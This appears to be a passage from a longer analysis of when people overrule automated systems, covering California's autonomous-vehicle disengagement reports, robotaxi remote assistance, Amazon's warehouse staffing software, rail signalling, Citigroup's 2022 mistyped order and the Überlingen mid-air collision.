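The threshold formula also favours early takeovers, because a crash is much worse than a moment's effort. Most of these takeovers will turn out to be unnecessary, as with the lorries held at the depot. This reasoning holds only if the driver drives safely once she has control, which is doubtful if she has just looked up from her phone.

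A driver who has stopped watching the road also rarely takes over, so her log looks like that of someone whose car works well. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has criticised Tesla for this reason. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, accuses the company of misleading customers with the name "Full Self-Driving", since the software still requires constant supervision.

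California publishes more about automated driving than most places, but its annual reports on test vehicles leave these drivers out. The reports exclude any testing of systems below Level 3, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated cars.

### What California counted as a disengagement

From 2014 until 2026, companies testing automated cars in California had to report each year how often the automated mode was switched off and why. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation that happened because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For a car without a driver, the safety criterion was a danger to the car, its occupants or the public. Companies also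 recorded the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement.

Companies described the causes of disengagements in their own words. In an early report, republished by techyes, Waymo attributed most of its disengagements to "software glitches", and dozens of others to "unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and reckless road users. These categories overlap. If a car mistakes a plastic bag for a rock and swerves, the company could reasonably file the event under any of the first three.

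The software can also disengage by mistake. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its automated system shut down. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic check might have read a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In a log, the shutdown would look like a correct response to a failure.

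The rule also left companies to decide when safety "required" a takeover. The Robot Report notes that if the car might have responded appropriately without help, some companies might report the disengagement and others might not. The DMV now describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the text of the rule. Given that discrepancy, companies probably interpreted the rule differently too.

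### Why the figures could not rank companies

In 2023, Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement, WeRide 21,191 and Waymo 17,311, according to The Robot Report. Waymo had the largest and most varied service area of the three, and the choice of roads alone can produce large differences, so the tenfold gap between Zoox and Waymo is not a reliable measure of how their software compares.

Suppose two companies use identical software that needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in cities. The first company drives 90 per cent of its test miles on motorways, and the second drives 90 per cent in cities. Over 100,000 miles, the first reports 29 disengagements and the second reports 181, so the first appears to be about six times as reliable.

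Disengagement counts also depend on the instructions given to test drivers. If one company tells them to take over whenever the car comes within a metre of a cyclist, and another only when a collision seems likely, the first would report more disengagements with the same software. Because journalists turned these reports into league tables, companies also had a reason to test on easier roads and count fewer events. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple went from one mile per disengagement to about 118 in a year, while sharply reducing its test mileage. Apple's software may have improved, but a change that large probably also reflects where the cars drove or what the company counted.

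Three companies, including Cruise, reported no disengagements in 2023. Cruise may have reported none partly because companies didn't have to report disengagements by cars operating under a deployment permit, the licence for commercial service. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The state withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

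Even comparing one company's figures from year to year needs care. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted that Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 in 2024, and said this hardly inspired confidence in the robotaxi service Nuro was preparing with Uber and Lucid. Nuro drove 157,561 test miles in 2025, an average of 646 miles per disengagement. The increase might mean that the software got worse, that Nuro drove more miles, or that it moved to harder streets before the launch.

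The DMV says the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Waymo objected in 2020 that the measure gave no relevant insight into what its software could do. Waymo had an interest in saying so, but the examples above support the objection.

### What companies must report since April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and don't necessarily indicate a failure. Companies testing with a driver must now report each time the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the software from driving reliably. Companies running cars without a driver must report "immobilizations", which are stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

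| Event | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over after a malfunction | Disengagement | System failure |
| Test driver takes over as a precaution | Disengagement, if the company thought safety required it | No report |
| Driverless car gets stuck and someone has to drive it away | Disengagement, during testing only | Immobilization |
| Driverless car stops, receives remote advice and drives on | No report | No report |
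| Private driver takes over from Level 2 assistance | No report | No report |

Companies must also report crashes, miles driven and, during testing, hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This measure is harder to influence than disengagements because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of whether an intervention was necessary.

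Test companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting, or until late August if the rules took effect on the day they were adopted. For cars already in commercial service, the first report on system failures covers the first full calendar quarter after that date, according to a California DMV memo (2026). Robotaxi operators must also report to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) confirms that the DMV's changes do not affect those requirements.

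The industry collectively opposed expanding the old reports, and the DMV accepted its argument. The argument has some merit, since counting precautionary takeovers penalises a company for employing careful test drivers. But those takeovers are also informative. If 30 test drivers in a row took over at the same junction before anything went wrong, they would have revealed a likely weakness. The new reports will leave those takeovers out. Companies also still have to decide whether a driver was responding to a malfunction, which isn't obvious when software that is working as designed chooses the wrong lane.

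### How remote assistance works

A driverless car requests remote help when it can't proceed or its software has low confidence in how to. A remote assistant looks at the information from the car and sends back an answer, an approval or a new goal, such as a different route around an obstruction. The car's software still steers, accelerates and brakes. If the car can't reach an assistant in time, it is often designed to move to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over.

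California distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person performs some or all of the driving in real time. Remote drivers need a state permit. The DMV had planned to require one for assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants don't drive and that individual permits would be a burden when staff change often.

Tesla's remote staff can advise a car or drive it, and the company told Markey that they can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. The other companies said that their assistants only advise and that the automated system decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo wrote that its automated driving system "can also reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

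In this arrangement, the software can overrule the person. But it sends a question because it lacks the information to decide, so it may also be unable to detect a wrong answer. This safeguard failed in Austin, when a car followed a mistaken answer and passed a stopped school bus.

The software could reduce this risk by asking a second assistant before the car moves, while accepting a single answer that tells it to wait. Suppose a car can't tell whether a police officer is waving it on or telling it to wait, and gives each a 50 per cent chance. If an assistant who is right 95 per cent of the time answers that the officer is waving it on, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the car should wait. If driving on wrongly is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever that chance is above 1 per cent, so it should get a second answer before moving.

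### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say* reports that Waymo said improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help.

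About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, including in the Philippines, and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office found no other company with a similar policy. California accepts foreign licences, but an assistant who has never studied American road rules may misjudge the kind of scene that confuses the software.

Markey also objects to the communication delay. One-way messages between Waymo's cars and its staff take an average of 150 milliseconds for staff in America and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be serious if someone were driving it remotely. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous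 delay for remote assistance. When the car is stationary and the assistant is deciding whether a road is closed, the time she takes to look at the picture probably matters more than the delay.

His central complaint is that without intervention rates the public can't judge the cars' "true level of autonomy". Withholding the rates does deprive regulators of useful information, but the rate alone would be a poor measure of safety. Suppose two services each meet 1,000 confusing situations a week. Service A requests help every time, and its assistants make 10 mistakes. Service B requests help 200 times, and its assistants make two mistakes, but its software makes 40 mistakes in the 800 cases it handles alone. Service B requests help a fifth as often but makes 42 mistakes, about four times as many. The fewer requests Waymo claims could come from better software or from software that guesses more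 often.

Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he had urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and that he was preparing legislation with reporting requirements. Markey uses his report to argue for regulation as well as to present his investigation, and he treats any dependence on people as a weakness. But a car that stops to check when its system is uncertain is arguably safer than one that doesn't.

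### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance is economical because cars seldom need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The Assembly committee's paper says the fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that stalled cars blocked emergency vehicles, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* says that Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

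An example with invented figures shows how quickly remote assistance can become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each answer takes half a minute. That is about eight people's work, so a staff of 12 can cope. If the traffic lights then go out, and every car requests help after each five minutes of driving, the 12 staff can still answer only 24 requests a minute. Each car gets an answer about once every 42 minutes. It drives for five minutes, then waits for about 36, possibly in the middle of a junction. To prevent any queue, the firm would need about ten times as many staff.

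This can happen even when the staff and the software perform as well as usual. Each request might be a sensible precaution if only one traffic light had failed. The committee's figures don't separate cars that were waiting for an answer from cars that had stopped for other reasons, so they don't show how much of the delay came from a queue like this.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute wait, but it doesn't ensure that a company has enough staff to help hundreds of cars. Waymo has also updated its software to handle traffic lights better in a blackout. If cars need less help as a result, the update addresses the cause more directly, but the software will also make more of these decisions with nobody checking them.

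Many of the 1,593 stops might not count as immobilizations under the new rules. The committee says the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to the depot. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove on after receiving an answer would not appear in the reports, because nobody had to drive or retrieve it.

### Trust and system gaps in the public record

The old reports combined takeovers caused by test drivers' distrust with those caused by software failures. The new ones should describe failures better but will contain almost nothing about trust, because taking over out of nervousness no longer leads to a report. Remote assistants' trust hardly affects how many requests they receive, because the software determines when to send them. The weight that designers program the software to give the assistants' answers is more relevant.

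Some information about remote help will become public, because a company that reports an immobilization must list what it tried before someone drove the car away. These lists will probably reveal advice that failed, but not advice that worked or that led a car into an error without stopping it. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists Waymo's reports to the commission, but while the commission reviews Waymo's confidentiality claims, the public copies omit the fields those claims cover.

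Gaps in the software are also visible without override records. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after its software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. In November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways because they had again driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If the software's confidence was too high to trigger a request for help, even a complete count of remote interventions would have missed the problem.

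To learn more, a regulator would need to know how often assistants' answers differed from the software's best guess, how often the software rejected an answer, and which of the two was right. Companies could collect some of this data by occasionally sending assistants questions from old journeys to which the companies already know the answers. They could also send assistants a few situations that the software had handled without help, to find out how often it should have asked.

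## The reasons staff give

Logs show when staff overrule software but seldom why, so researchers and employers also ask the staff. Their answers can reveal faults that no log would record, but staff may leave out embarrassing reasons or be mistaken about why they acted.

### Amazon's warehouse managers

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and Slack messages from warehouse managers. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an account of that article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the managers objected to tools that plan and track staffing. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving employees between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in.

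The load-balancing tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon's documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the forecast may multiply the hours by the cost of labour and leave out any harm from moving workers at the wrong moment. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

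Some managers ignored the recommendations. Others asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls, or wanted site heads to have their own off switch. Amazon also acknowledged in its documents that some sites used more people than the plan allowed, "hid" hours by editing time records by hand, and exploited loopholes in the system.

One complaint was that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in the number of parcels. Whether that is a mistake depends on how long the dips last. Suppose an employee needs four minutes to walk to another area and four to walk back. Moving her gains working time only if the dip lasts more than eight minutes, and software that checks every three minutes will react to many shorter dips. Amazon could test this complaint against its own parcel records.

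Other managers said that the software took people away from urgent work or stopped managers from giving idle employees something to do. Employees sometimes couldn't accept new tasks while systems synchronised. One manager blamed the automatic staff moves for parcels that kept circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time, and wanted the system turned off until Amazon fixed it. If these descriptions are accurate, the managers could have objected without special knowledge or a dislike of algorithms.

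Another manager asked whether the software understood that "Henry", who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than "Henrietta", who was 67, under five feet tall and weighed less than 100 pounds. The software lacks this information, but Amazon may have good reasons not to supply it. Assigning work by age could lead to a discrimination claim, and size is only a rough guide to how well someone works. The software could instead use each employee's measured speed at each job, but that would require closer monitoring.

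Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect productivity, or because they thought they needed more than the software recommended. These motives are hard to tell apart. Suppose each of ten managers keeps two extra people in case of a rush. Each may believe her area needs them, but if rushes seldom happen everywhere at once, the warehouse could manage with far fewer than 20 spare people.

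### The case for enforcement, and Amazon's reply

Amazon concluded that advice alone wasn't enough, because manual changes and old habits weakened even the best models. It also argued, in a document that El HuffPost quotes, that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. The argument has some merit, because if the software recommends eight people for an area and the manager keeps ten, nobody finds out whether eight would have coped. But Zalando got this kind of evidence about its prices by blocking a random share of overrides for about two weeks.

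Amazon's plan goes further. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company's measures of success for the year include fewer manual interventions in staffing.

A target like that could encourage managers to hide hours, which would spoil the data. Suppose an area needs ten people and the software recommends eight. The manager uses ten but books two of them to another area, so the records show eight people handled all the parcels. If the software learns from those records, it will recommend eight again the next day. The override log is empty and the software looks accurate, although its recommendation is still two people short.

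Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the article was wrong. It said that the trial was small, that managers made the final decisions, that the documents dated from an early stage, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It added that only a few managers used the Slack channel, which existed to collect feedback on the pilot. That is a fair point about the messages, because people whose software works well have little reason to write in. The messages show what can go wrong but not how often. However, Amazon's own conclusion that advice wasn't enough suggests that departures were common enough to worry the company.

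BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* explains the dispute by saying that workers "simply didn't trust" the recommendations. Most of the reported complaints are narrower than general distrust. A manager could think highly of the software and still want it off while parcels are circling the building. The manager who asked for an immediate shutdown promised to explain later, which could mean that the fault was urgent or that the manager did not yet have a good reason.

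Shopifreaks suggests two further motives. Amazon still holds managers accountable for decisions it wants the software to make, and managers may suspect that the software will eventually replace them. None of the reported messages mentions job losses, but few people would raise that fear in a channel run by their employer.

### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

When two trains approach a junction, someone has to decide which goes first and set its route. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three ways of dividing this work. In the least automated, the signaller is responsible for the movement of every train. In the next, trains run along pre-defined paths. In the most automated, software sets routes using timetable information, and the signaller steps in when she thinks it is about to make a poor choice.

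Fixed paths are less flexible, but the signaller always knows what will happen next. When the software chooses, she may have to guess whether it will send a late express or a punctual stopping train first. Suppose it chooses correctly for 95 trains in every 100, but she learns its choice too late to change it. For 20 of the trains, a wrong choice would cause a long delay, so she sets those routes herself. On average, 19 of these 20 interventions will be unnecessary.

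If the signaller's screen showed the software's choices five minutes ahead, she could let 19 of the 20 stand and correct the other one. Her interventions would drop from 20 to 1 even though the software was no more accurate. An employer who had looked only at the 20 interventions might have spent money on improving the algorithm instead of the display.

In *Understanding is key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied trust among experienced signallers at work. They observed signallers in four signalling centres, each for 90 minutes, and sorted everything the signallers did into five categories. *Structured observations of automation use*, an earlier account of such observations by Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, lists the categories as intervention, monitoring, communications, quiet time and planning. In that account, observers made a new entry every five seconds.

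Observation of this kind can detect distrust that an override log would miss. A signaller who constantly monitors the software but never changes a route has an override rate of zero, and so does a colleague who pays it no attention. The entries for monitoring and quiet time would distinguish the two, but they wouldn't show why either behaved that way. The watchful signaller might be nervous about the software or just conscientious.

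The researchers concluded that understanding the automation is central to trusting it. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) had already linked signallers' use of the automation to whether they could understand and predict it. Signallers have been reluctant to work with the software, and have even turned it off, when they couldn't tell what it was about to do or had too little time to step in.

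This emphasis differs from that of the forecasting experiments, where people mostly reacted to seeing a model's errors. Those participants had little reason to care how the model worked, because they only had to decide whether to bet on it. A signaller has to know what the software is about to do early enough to stop it, so in Lee and See's terms her trust depends on process as well as performance.

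Four signalling centres are a small sample, and the link between understanding and trust could run in either direction. A signaller who trusts the software enough to leave it running has more chances to learn its habits. People can also think they understand a system when they don't. Researchers could test signallers' understanding by asking them to predict what the software will do with the next 20 trains.

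Staff who understand a system better don't necessarily intervene less. If a signaller learns that the software doesn't account for passengers changing trains, she may step in more often when a connection is at risk and let its decisions about other trains stand.

### Tricks and games on the warehouse floor

Warehouse workers below manager level seldom have the authority to override automated decisions, but they find other ways to resist. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years following the online communities of workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres and interviewing 16 workers. Amazon tracks their work with productivity targets, electronic devices, and barcodes on products and badges, and the workers respond with what they call "tricks".

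Cheon and Erickson also found that the labour recorded by the system differed from the labour people did, and that someone had to resolve the difference. This matters for the hours that Amazon accused managers of hiding, because a manager might edit the record by hand either to conceal two extra people or to correct an entry that puts an employee in the wrong area for the morning. A count of manual edits would therefore overstate concealment, and banning them would stop some managers from fixing the firm's data.

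Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks by drawing on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and watched machine operators compete to beat their quotas. He thought that neither extra pay nor pressure from above fully explained their dedication. Winning made a dull job bearable and increased the company's output. The researchers argue that warehouse workers' resistance can also be a form of consent, because people who bend the rules may still be working on the company's terms.

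A manager who gets around the staffing software may enjoy it in the same way, though she is unlikely to tell Amazon that. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this motive is, but workers probably speak more freely to researchers they have come to know than in a company's feedback channel.

### Sorting the reasons and testing them

Most of the reasons staff give for overruling software fall into six groups. Each implies a pattern that a firm could look for in staff behaviour.

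| Reason | Example | What one would expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Amazon's software doesn't know who is good at which job | Overrides are concentrated where the missing fact matters, and they improve results there |
| Unpredictability | A signaller can't tell which train the software will favour | Overrides fall when staff can see the plan in advance |
| Accountability | A manager answers for an area that the software has staffed | Overrides rise after someone gets the blame for a shortage |
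| Workload | A vending machine worker has to swap the drinks | Staff comply more when the instructions take less effort |
| Pay | A ride-hailing driver has to cross town without a fare | Overrides change when the bonus or the fare does |
| Loss of control | Managers want their own off switch | Staff accept the software more readily once they can adjust it slightly |

Staff can have several reasons for a single override. An Amazon manager who keeps two extra people may know that a lorry is about to arrive, fear a reprimand if the parcels pile up, and resent being told what to do. If asked for one reason, she will probably mention the lorry. That reason may be true, but she might have kept the two people even if no lorry were coming.

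Reasons are most convincing when people give them before they act, because they don't yet have a decision to excuse. Before the Credit2B trial, some lenders said in a survey that the model was weaker for businesses they knew personally. The slider later helped most with private companies that had no social media accounts. The two groups probably overlap, so the lenders' explanation fits their behaviour. However, few lenders answered the survey, and those who knew their customers best may have been the most eager to answer.

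The explanation given by the Tokyo vending machine workers fits their behavior less well. They mainly blamed the extra work of swapping drinks, yet they followed the algorithm more willingly when it included their own sales forecasts, which didn't make the swapping any easier. The work was probably a real obstacle, but it may also have been easier to mention than a wish to be consulted.

Staff sometimes defend all their overrides with a reason that is true of only some. Suppliers' tips probably helped the car parts buyers with new parts, but the buyers also vetoed the removal of older parts, for which tips were apparently much less useful. A buyer explaining her vetoes will naturally remember the time a supplier's tip helped.

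People can also give sincere reasons that are wrong. In the experiment with 14 Swedish air traffic controllers, seven had consistently arranged the aircraft in a way that none of the 14 later said they would choose. If one of the seven had rejected that arrangement when a computer proposed it, she might have explained convincingly why it was a bad idea.

The hidden hours at Amazon are harder to interpret. A manager who believed that the software was underestimating her needs would have a good reason to keep the extra people openly, because the record would then support her. Hiding them destroys that evidence, which suggests that accountability was part of the reason. Her complaint may still have been true, since she also has parcels to move that day and may face awkward questions about every open override.

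### Drop-down reason codes

Many companies could collect reasons with less effort by making staff choose one from a menu whenever they override. The answers are easy to count, but they depend heavily on which options the menu offers. A designer who had never seen Amazon's systems fail to synchronise wouldn't have thought to list that as a reason, so managers who suffered from it would have chosen "other" or the closest match. Managers did describe the fault in their Slack messages, though the messages were untidy and unrepresentative.

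Staff are also unlikely to pick "this will protect my bonus" or "I don't want the blame" from the menu, even if the firm offers those options. Bank officers are similarly unlikely to choose the American bank supervisor's category of "gut feeling", especially as the supervisor urged banks to phase out overrides they couldn't show to be effective. An officer with a hunch can usually find some fact to record instead. Electricity companies that must explain late changes to their bids have a similar reason to word their explanations with the regulator in mind.

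Staff also learn which code causes the least trouble. Suppose "customer request" goes through at once, while "disagree with recommendation" needs a supervisor's approval. Within a few weeks, recorded customer requests will probably surge. The order of the list can also affect what staff choose when they're in a hurry. A firm can measure this by shuffling the options at random. If 40 per cent of staff choose "stock damaged" when it comes first and 15 per cent when it comes last, its position accounts for the 25-point difference, and the higher figure isn't a reliable count of damaged stock.

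Reason codes are more useful when someone can check them against another record. Suppose a haulage firm's dispatchers override 300 assignments in a month and code 120 of them as "driver unavailable". The firm's records show that in 90 of those cases the driver had run out of legal driving hours or was on leave. The software evidently lacked data that the firm already had, and connecting the two systems should prevent most of those overrides. The firm would need to ask the dispatchers about the other 30, because some drivers may have promised to be home for a birthday and some dispatchers may have picked the first code that sounded acceptable.

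A reason code can be accurate and still not explain the override. Suppose a shop manager changes 100 of the software's orders and codes 60 of them "local event", and the town's calendar confirms all 60. If there was also an event on 60 per cent of the days when she accepted the order, events don't distinguish the orders she changed from the ones she accepted. The firm can check this only if it also records the circumstances of a sample of the orders she accepted.

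## Incident investigations

Interviews and reason codes record how staff explain an override afterwards. When an override ends in an accident or a large loss, official investigators can often recover what happened from video, radio recordings and computer logs. They can establish the order of events to the second, find out what each person could see, and examine the question or buttons the decision-maker faced.

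### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It was facing the bus across an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, three cars travelling the same way as the bus then drove past it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

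The car had sent the assistant a question that combined two others, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would at least have shown which mistake the assistant was making. Cars were also streaming past the bus, which may have misled the assistant into thinking that it wasn't loading. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't describe the assistant's screen or say how long the answer took, so nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether the assistant was careless or had a poor view.

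The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Waymo school bus incidents, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The January incident came after Waymo had updated the software of 3,067 cars in a recall meant to stop them passing school buses. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations does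 not show that the violations stopped, because a violation can go unnoticed or uncited.

The January sequence suggests that a software update could fail if it only made the cars better at recognising buses, because a wrong answer could still set a stopped car moving again. The NTSB has described this sequence in only one incident, so the other violations may have had different causes.

### A mistyped order at Citigroup

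On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the order's value. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created a $444 billion order spread over 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, gives the sequence minute by minute.

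The trader checked the order's size in a field that should have multiplied the units by the index's latest price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some came from "hard" blocks, which traders can't override, but most came from "soft" blocks, which they can. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

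| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Left after checks in the trading algorithm's system | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm began selling in small portions, and a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw a large and growing short position instead of the long one they expected, and went back to find the error. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

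Two other teams could have stopped the order sooner. One was covering for absent colleagues and didn't act on 284 alerts about oversized orders while it searched the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The other used a monitoring system that had filtered out nearly all the alerts, and emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

### Warnings that staff dismiss

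The trader's click is weak evidence of how much they trusted the warnings, because they hadn't read most of them. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. One soft warning covered the total value of the basket and should have been the most useful, but the price feed was down, so it gave no figure and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed because it put every kind of warning in one list and let traders override them without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks, likewise describes alerts that traders could easily "click through". The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total, partly over this trade.

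If one pop-up in 1,000 hid a mistake as costly as this one, dismissing a pop-up unread would carry an expected loss of $48,000, and Citigroup would gain from having someone spend 20 minutes on each. But the trader sees 999 harmless pop-ups for every dangerous one and has to hedge a client's trade before prices move, so has good reason to click through. A short warning that the order was thousands of times larger than the trader's last one would take seconds to read and might suit both the trader and the firm.

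A clear figure isn't always enough, though. The final box showed $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK". They had already seen the number they expected and dismissed one pop-up, so they may have treated the box as another routine step.

Both regulators put more weight on the missing hard block. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. The London system applied its hard limits to individual stocks, so it removed 58 of the largest orders and let the other 291 go ahead. Holding the entire basket whenever one part hit a hard limit would also have stopped the trade. But staff can't override a hard limit even when they are right, so one set too low will block genuine trades.

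Citigroup had already loosened another safeguard, probably for this reason. Its trading system suspended sales of a stock if the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. Over the next two weeks, Citigroup put it back to 5 per cent, added a $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

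Citigroup had also had trouble with alerts in May 2018, when an exchange rejected two matching orders, one to buy and one to sell 3.5 million shares, because each was too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split the order in two and sent the first part back, but did not notice the alert for the sale until the market had closed. The mistake cost $2.7 million. The alert screen, which was part of a different system from the 2022 pop-up, listed messages in sequence, and Citigroup's own review concluded that it should rank them by size.

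### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When a collision threatens, it warns the pilots and then issues an advisory directing one crew to climb and the other to descend. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radio and radar. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

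| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS directs it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing starts to descend |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the advisory to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
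| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, and they had reason to think he was better informed. He had spoken first, mentioned the other aircraft and then repeated his order. They couldn't know that he was working two desks alone while a colleague rested, that maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his radar screen, or that he didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. He also told them the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was to the left.

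The controller had noticed the conflict late because he was also handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency, and a phone fault kept him from calling the airport where it was due to land. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory. He followed TCAS promptly, but his crew didn't report it for 23 seconds, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

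The danger arose when one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Both crews would probably have survived if they had relied on the same source. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The BFU found that the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level.

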